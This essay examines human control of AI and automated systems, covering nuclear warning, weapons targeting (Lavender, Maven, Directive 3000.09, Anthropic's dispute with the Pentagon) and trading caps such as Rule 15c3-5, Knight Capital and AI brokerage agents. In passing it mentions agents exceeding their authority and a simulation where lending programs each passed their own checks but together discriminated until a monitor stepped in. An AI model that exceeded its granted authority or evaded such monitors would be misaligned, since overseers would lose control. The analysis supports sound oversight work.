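In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).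 One of CNN's four anonymous sources described the report as "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*).

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and CNN did not report exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the mistake. The operation was a boarding, which is very different from a nuclear launch. People caught the error in time, which supports human review, but they had longer to do so than a president would have during a missile attack.

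A ban on AI launch decisions would not have applied to any of this, because a person wrote the report and other people acted on it. Even the broader 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform a nuclear decision might not have helped in a similar case, because the analyst was a human in the loop. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officers had formal authority over the operation, but some of the real authority had passed to whatever produced the description of the cargo.

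Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming center at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors it does not flag.

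The Soviet Union had a similar problem with a computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise held weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Only people had the power to launch nuclear weapons, but they were relying on distorted information about the American threat.

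### Checking the information and the rivals

A remedy has to cover the steps before the launch decision. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed country conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Reviewers would look for AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as well as in the launch system. The organization argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that they need AI to keep up.

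AI also makes the reviews harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but both assumptions may be false for AI. A periodic review can go out of date quickly if the software changes every few months. Governments might need to repeat part of the review after each major update, which would give the people running these systems a reason to update them less often.

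Another safeguard would be to require confirmation from a source that does not depend on the same AI. US warning officers already look for agreement between satellites and radars, which work in different ways and are unlikely to fail together. If two independent checks are each wrong once in 100 cases, both are wrong together only once in 10,000. Checks that rely on the same AI model may make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. In the Chinese ship case, a rule requiring someone to identify the cargo from the original evidence, without the chatbot, might have stopped the operation before any planes took off.

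Agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards", according to Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). Each country can adopt such safeguards but cannot easily confirm that a rival has done the same. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program makes a decision, because that depends on software and procedures that governments guard closely. A country could show inspectors an officer turning a launch key and change the software the next day. Showing them the software too might reveal how to attack the system.

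Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that an unverifiable treaty is "toothless" is weaker for a treaty reserving launch decisions for people than for a pause in AI development. A government that already prefers to leave the launch decision to people has little reason to cheat. If a government automated launches to frighten its enemies, it would have to tell them, and they would then know it had broken its promise.

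Other breaches would be easier to hide. A country could secretly build a system like Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation, or let AI write the assessments its leaders rely on. The second is more tempting because it saves time and labor every day without formally breaking the promise to leave launch decisions to people. Governments could begin by telling each other which steps of their warning systems use AI and agreeing to report false alarms over existing hotlines. These measures would not expose a government determined to cheat, but they would give an officer in Petrov's position more information for judging whether a warning is real.

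## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting: required human judgment

A government gives up almost nothing by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch, because it hopes never to launch. But an army at war makes thousands of decisions to fire conventional weapons, often at targets that move or shoot back, and each pause for approval can let a target escape or get a soldier killed. The American rule for these decisions is looser than the one for nuclear weapons. It requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot.

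### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank a soldier has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, but one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target.

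The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a "human in the loop." *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the directive was rewritten, pointed out that this phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

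The directive sets conditions that make human judgment possible, but does not say how much judgment is appropriate. The military must test each weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must show operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and trained operators must be able to switch its functions on and off. A commander can therefore exercise all the required judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, place and time, without ever seeing the target it hits. The time and area limits restrict the weapon much as a spending limit restricts what a bank's payment agent may send.

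Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without clarifying it. A reasonable argument for leaving it open is that no single standard would suit both a ship's gun, which has seconds to respond to a volley of missiles, and a drone looking for a truck, which may have hours. But a flexible standard can also be weakened under pressure, because a commander who wants to hand over more decisions can argue that less human judgment has become appropriate against a faster enemy.

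The directive's more precise limit is a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's research chief must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the Pentagon's acquisition chief. An approval does not expire, but a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review.

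Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber operations. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A weapon that receives a waiver must still allow human judgment, but the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver. This makes the review easiest to skip in urgent situations, when it matters most because the pressure to hand over decisions is greatest.

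In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or those that did had received waivers. The review may have discouraged risky proposals before anyone submitted them. The exemptions may also have been broad enough to cover every weapon.

Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, increases congressional oversight of the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and gives lawmakers a view of its legal analysis, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Under this reporting requirement, the Pentagon still makes the decision, but lawmakers, who control its budget, can see how loosely officials interpret the word "appropriate".

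Pentagon leaders were also pushing for speed. Kraus describes an AI Acceleration Strategy that treats moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" and creates a Barrier Removal Board to remove whatever slows AI adoption. A senior review that adds months to a weapons program could easily look like such a barrier.

### What the Senate committee wrote

The Pentagon can change its own directive at any time. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would put the directive's main requirement into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. This is the same bill that contains the ban on AI launch decisions. Section 1647 adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, had proposed similar language,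 according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The draft gives the principle more content than the directive does. Arms Control Today lists the main clauses, and each has a practical limit:

| Clause | What it would require | Where it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Operators can watch the weapon during its mission | Applies only "when appropriate given system design" |
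| Termination | Commanders or operators can intervene or stop the use of force | Needs a working radio link and enough time |
| Manual control | Fail-safe mechanisms let people take over | Helps only if operators have practiced without the AI |
| Records | The military keeps the data and logic behind each choice of target | Helps investigators after a strike |
| Incident repository | The Pentagon collects failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Depends on units reporting their own mistakes |

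The supervision and termination clauses bind the Pentagon only "to the maximum extent practicable". The repository clause may prove the most useful in the long run. Nobody outside the military can now tell how often such systems nearly hit the wrong target, and a count of near misses would give later reviewers evidence other than disasters.

Another clause sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. These are levels of danger, and the definitions do not state how much judgment each level requires, so the committee still left the directive's vague phrase undefined.

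The same section makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". Elsewhere, the draft would create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems and promote the use of AI agents "at scale and speed". It also calls for an assessment of how AI affects military personnel's skills. Lawmakers seem to want the Pentagon to delegate more to AI and supervise the result. They would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

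Much of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill called for "continuous and rigorous" human oversight, while the committee's version calls for "appropriate" oversight. Under the Coons–Reed bill, each approval would also expire after three years. An unusual exception would let the Pentagon field a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the Pentagon found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, told Congress, and received no objection from a defense committee within 30 days. Supervision would then be the default, and the military would need evidence to justify an exception. But the Pentagon would produce that evidence itself, and 30 days is little time to check it.

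Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is stricter. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. The weapon could not expand its target list, operating area or time limit without a person's explicit authorization. If an uncrewed weapon lost contact with its operators, it could attack only targets that a person had already selected.

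The rule about lost contact is the clearest limit in any of these proposals, and probably the one that carries the greatest military disadvantage. Engineers can test it by cutting the link and watching what the weapon does. But jamming radio links is a standard defense against drones, and a drone that can pick its own targets keeps working when jammed. An army that followed Schiff's rule against an enemy that did not would lose some of its drones' usefulness whenever the enemy jammed them. The accountability clause is easier to satisfy formally, since one senior officer could be named as accountable for a "class of engagements" that includes thousands of strikes.

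Like the nuclear ban, none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and Congress could still change or drop them.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

These rules mostly concern weapons that choose their own targets. In the best-documented uses of AI in recent wars, however, software proposes targets, people approve them, and ordinary aircraft drop the bombs. Under the American definitions, a weapon used this way is at most semi-autonomous because a person selects each target, so it would not need the senior review. Software that only draws up target lists may not count as a weapon system.

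Israel's military used such software in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described one program in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

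According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the program right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program then signaled when the person had gone home. Officers said they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

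At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, roughly nine years of full-time work. If the error rate of 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would catch only the errors where the program had marked a woman. It would miss a civilian man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

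The officer here resembles the one in the bank example who signs 400 payments and examines 20, except that he looks briefly at every case and learns almost nothing from any of them. His commanders still decided how high a rating made someone a target and how many civilian deaths to accept, and those choices may have caused more deaths than the program's mistakes. Blaming the software for the whole result would understate the commanders' responsibility.

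The Israeli military disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the error rate or the time officers spent. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent examination while officers under pressure only glance at each target.

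### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps match them with weapons. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco (2024) found that about 20 people in an Army unit using the system could do the targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

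Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that one officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. In the tests she described, people identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and in snow Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those accuracy figures are old, and the software has surely improved. The short time per target is the more lasting problem, because better software gives an officer more proposals to review and fewer obvious reasons to doubt them.

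On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that week that Maven, running Anthropic's AI model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military had to check a large number of targets before the strikes began. Planners had prepared for weeks and many people worked in parallel, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone had to review each target.

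One of that day's strikes destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Officers had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence in which the building was still listed as military.

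Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Lawmakers asked whether AI had picked the building, while officials told the Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. If the officials are right, the strike was the kind of mistake that armies made long before AI, such as the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted from faulty targeting data. Even so, a system that turns a database into a ranked list of targets within hours passes on the database's errors just as quickly. Someone comparing the coordinates with recent satellite images could have seen a school with its own wall and entrance. The public evidence does not show whether anyone had the time or responsibility to make that comparison.

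Some proposals in Congress would cover this kind of software. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* applies to AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. A senior official would have to approve each application in writing before the military used it, and the Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days ahead, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. This would bring Maven under a review like the one for autonomous weapons. But the official would approve the system only once, so the review would not give more time to the officer signing off on 80 targets an hour.

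The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a House bill, would for five years require anyone using an autonomous weapon to kill to verify the individual target with a source not produced by AI alone. A similar rule for target lists would have considerably changed the 20-second review of Lavender's targets. It might not have helped in Minab, because humans apparently produced the outdated intelligence, which would therefore have counted as the second source. The second source would have to be recent as well as independent. Checking it also takes time, and a commander who believes that speed will win the war has a reason to rush the check.

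### A limit set by a supplier

Anthropic, which makes Claude, sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February 2026 statement that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He did not oppose military AI in general and accepted partly autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that it should be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that military decisions belong to officials who answer to elected leaders, and that a company should not have a veto over them.

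The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work. Anthropic sued. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

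The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. Neither settles who should decide how much authority the military gives to AI.

The government has reason to worry about depending on a supplier. An army cannot plan around a tool that its maker might restrict or withdraw during a war, and a company's managers are not accountable to voters. This argument applies equally to a supplier whose limits are too loose or change without notice. Anthropic also has a point, because it knows better than most of its customers how its models fail. Its proposed limit on autonomous weapons would have added a safeguard to Directive 3000.09, since the Pentagon can revise or waive the directive alone but needs the other party's consent to change a contract.

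The limit was weak for a different reason: the Pentagon has other suppliers. Kraus notes that its internal AI platform already offered models from companies such as Google and xAI. A company that refuses to allow a use gives up the contract, and the military can often get the same capability from a rival that accepts. Anthropic is in the position of the firm that kept its review in the earlier example of two competing firms. A supplier's refusal can limit the military only if its product is hard to replace or the other suppliers also refuse.

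The dispute may still influence the law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked it to two restrictions in the Senate committee's draft. One would prohibit using autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and the other would restrict the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. The first restriction is weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because it permits an autonomous weapon once the Pentagon considers the level of judgment appropriate. But it would apply to every supplier's model, so no company could win a contract by offering to ignore it.

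### Drafting rules and building a command

A national law cannot bind an enemy, so some governments have sought international rules. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments left open whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

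As with nuclear launch, inspectors could not verify compliance by looking at the weapons, because a software update can let a drone fire without an operator's approval. Governments also have more to gain by cheating than they do with nuclear launch, since autonomy helps in every battle. A rule would be easier to enforce if following it left evidence. After a strike on a hospital, for example, investigators could check the records to find out which person chose the target, if the army had kept those records and was willing to hand them over.

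Nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command that will combine the military's drone efforts. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A single command could make restraint easier, because one commander could set common training and rules for supervision, but it will also give a large organization a stake in wider autonomy. If the command and the Geneva talks both keep to schedule, the command will have been buying weapons and training crews for about a year when the experts in Geneva finish their text, and American negotiators will know which of those weapons a strict rule would prohibit.

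## Automated trading: caps enforced by machines

Governments are still arguing about how much a person must decide before a weapon fires. Stock markets settled a similar question years ago by letting computers send orders that no person sees first. Instead of human approval, brokers and exchanges rely on caps that software enforces.

### Why nobody approves each order

People once handled share orders by telephone or on the exchange floor. By 2010, a single trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. A person who took ten seconds to approve each order would need almost three hours to approve one second's worth.

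Having a person watch the program and step in was also too slow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave an example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff take two minutes to notice, it has already sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

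Investors reach an exchange through a broker, which is responsible for everything sent under its name. Some brokers nevertheless let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, a practice called "naked" access. By one estimate, it accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. Other brokers refused to offer it because of the danger, but they risked losing business to those that did, much like the two firms deciding whether to keep human review. The SEC expected that competition could eventually force them to offer it too.

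### A limit in front of the market

In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended naked access. Under the rule, a broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. The software must also reject apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2.

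The limits count orders when they are sent rather than when trades complete, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure in between. If a broker splits a customer's $1 million limit equally among five exchanges, the customer can send at most $200,000 of orders to any one of them, even if it sends none to the other four.

The broker must control these checks itself, with a narrow exception for customers that are also brokers. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of its own limits "would be policing itself".

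The rule sets no dollar limit, so each broker chooses its own. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. A broker could choose a very high limit, but it would risk its own money if the customer could not pay.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had limits, but they were not connected to its orders. The SEC describes what followed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

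Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and did not test whether the function still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that switch arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

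Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

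Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. Nobody had told the technical staff when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too.

The most important missing control was a limit that could automatically stop the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second if it had been able to block orders, and a $100 million limit would have done so in about 40 seconds. Software that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could also have caught the fault.

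Rule 15c3-5 had already applied to Knight for a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. This wording was a drafting error, which he did not notice.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC 2013). Its trading loss was almost 40 times larger, so firms probably have a stronger reason to install working limits from fear of such a loss than from fear of a fine. But that fear only motivates a firm that knows its limits do not work.

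### Throttles and kill functions

European rules that took effect in 2018 include a control that might have stopped Power Peg. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading system to shut off automatically after it has run a strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Trading therefore stops if nobody acts, whereas at Knight it continued.

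Firms must also have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers this essential when an algorithm goes wrong. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too, for instance to cancel the orders of a member that cannot do so itself.

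A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so it would not have undone the 4 million that Knight had already made. It may also depend on someone deciding to use it. The EU rules require alerts within five seconds of a problem, and in that time a program sending 1,000 orders a second can send 5,000 more.

The European rules still reserve some decisions for people, though not decisions about ordinary orders. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize each trading program before the firm uses it, and again after any substantial update. If the firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must approve it. These decisions are rare enough for someone to examine each one properly, which nobody could do with 1,000 orders a second.

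### The flash crash

Limits on each firm's trading do not limit the combined effect of all firms on the market. The program at the center of the crash of May 6, 2010 followed its user's instructions, yet American share prices fell by more than 5% in minutes before recovering.

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to hedge shares it owned, according to the official findings quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

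High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program's pace was linked to volume, so it responded by selling faster, CNNMoney (2010) reported. That link seems cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales, but the resales counted as volume too. Suppose each contract changes hands 12 times within a minute. If the program sells 1,000 contracts, the volume reaches 12,000, and 9% of that is 1,080. The program then sells more in the next minute even if no new traders join.

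Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the shock to other venues within minutes. Many firms' programs stopped trading when they detected abnormal prices. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny.

A credit limit would probably not have prevented the crash. The fund company could afford the sale, and its program sold the contracts in small pieces. Rule 15c3-5 came six months later and covers securities, not futures. The damage came largely from the way many firms' programs reacted to one another. Payment agents could similarly jam a payment system if each prudently held back cash.

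Exchanges can limit this kind of damage by pausing trading for everyone. During the crash, the futures exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterward. The market-wide halt never triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell just short of the 10% then required. Regulators later lowered the threshold, switched to the S&P 500 and introduced price bands for individual shares.

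The main American and European caps now work at different levels:

| Cap | Who applies it | What triggers it | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital limit (US) | Broker | An order would exceed the limit | Exposure falls, or the broker raises the limit |
| Throttle (EU) | Trading firm | A strategy has run a set number of times | A designated employee turns the system back on |
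| Kill function (EU) | Trading firm or exchange | An emergency, such as a faulty program | The firm sends new orders |
| Single-stock pause (US) | Exchange | The price stays at the edge of its allowed band for 15 seconds | Usually after five minutes |
| Market-wide halt (US) | All exchanges | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day if the fall reaches 20% |

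The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, but it does not correct a bad price. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins.

### Why the caps survived competition

The market access rule has lasted since 2010, even though traders have spent heavily to become slightly faster than their rivals. One reason is that it covers every broker with direct access to a US stock exchange, so a trader cannot escape it by changing brokers. Careful brokers also had little to lose from the rule, because it made their competitors be careful too. Nearly everyone who commented on the SEC's proposal supported its aim.

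The checks also run at the speed of the trading and, unlike human review, get faster as computers do. They still cause some delay, which the SEC conceded could limit trading by some smaller firms.

The caps are also cheap. The SEC estimated the ongoing cost at about $82,000 a year for each broker, or $113 million for all 1,375. Americans traded roughly 8 billion shares a day at the time, so this came to less than a hundredth of a cent per share. One commenter expected compliance to cost 10 to 20 times that much, but even this would have been only about a tenth of a cent per share, which mainly high-speed traders would notice.

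Inspectors can test whether software blocks an order above a limit, but they can rarely tell how much thought an officer gave to an approval. Knight's records were good enough for the SEC to trace the failure to a single server, though only after the loss, and the annual certificate had contained no warning.

Traders may also tolerate these caps because they restrict little. A fund can let an AI choose all its investments, as long as each order stays within the limits. The EU's testing requirements do not cover a program that chooses investments but leaves people to place the orders by hand. This exemption treats the person placing the order as a safeguard, although that person may just type in whatever the program proposes.

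No cap limits how much of the market is automated. AI could come to decide which companies across a whole economy attract investment without any order breaking a limit. The caps protect against sudden, expensive accidents but do little to preserve people's influence over where money goes.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Older trading programs followed instructions their programmers had written. In 2026, several American brokers began letting ordinary customers hand their accounts to AI agents, which can work out how to pursue a goal themselves. Public started on March 31, Robinhood on May 27 and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can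 now trade your money* (2026).

A customer who sets the limit can also raise it, which resembles the self-policing that the SEC rejected in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 still applies when an agent's share orders pass through a broker, but it was meant to protect brokers and markets, so an agent can stay within its credit limit and still lose everything in the customer's account. The rule covers only securities, so it does not apply to Bitcoin trading.

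On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about these services and asked for answers by July 31. One concern was that Robinhood treats customers' agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. Another was that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades, which no limit on a single account would prevent. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

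FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has issued advice rather than caps. *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, suggests that firms "may wish to consider" where to keep a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents do. In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that firms were exploring agents that execute trades, among other kinds. He warned that agents might exceed their authority, but added that his post created no new requirements and that existing rules still applied.

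The next report, published on December 7, 2026, was more specific. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to systems that trade, pay or change accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). If brokers followed the last suggestion, their own agents could not trade. But they don't have to follow it, and they already sell customers a service that lets agents trade.

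British and international regulators have also relied mostly on existing rules and monitoring. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. That September, the Financial Conduct Authority said it planned no extra regulations for AI. An October 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, focused on tracking AI use and reliance on a few suppliers. None of the three set a maximum sum that an AI may trade, lend or pay, or required a person to approve its decisions. In Europe, automated credit scoring also comes under data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

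### Permissions that expire

A proposal from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander would add a time limit on an agent's authority, which these rules lack. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes "bounded decision authority", which separates what an agent is able to do from what it may do. A first filter removes actions that the bank's rules prohibit altogether, and a second removes actions that the agent is not currently authorized to take. The agent can take the remaining actions alone, but it must refer to a person any action that passes only the first filter.

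Each agent has one of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect, and at the highest, people only audit the results and review exceptions. A person must approve each promotion to a higher level based on evidence such as stress tests, and the new authority has a time limit and requires recertification. A violation can lead to immediate demotion or suspension.

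Nobody has field-tested the proposal yet, but Knight and the flash crash give some idea of how it might perform. At Knight, an expiring permission could have disabled Power Peg years before 2012, or forced someone to test it after the change in 2005, but only if Knight had kept an accurate list of what was running. Knight's written description of its controls left out important trading systems for months, and a function missing from the list would never have come up for renewal.

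The flash crash is a harder case because it arose from many programs acting together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring all of a bank's agents as a group, and simulated this with 200 simple lending programs. The programs judged two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one with sparser credit records. Every program passed its own check by giving the same decision to applicants with the same score. But the scores penalized uncertainty, and the programs grew more cautious in response to shared information about losses. The gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. When a monitor demoted some programs and corrected their behavior, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

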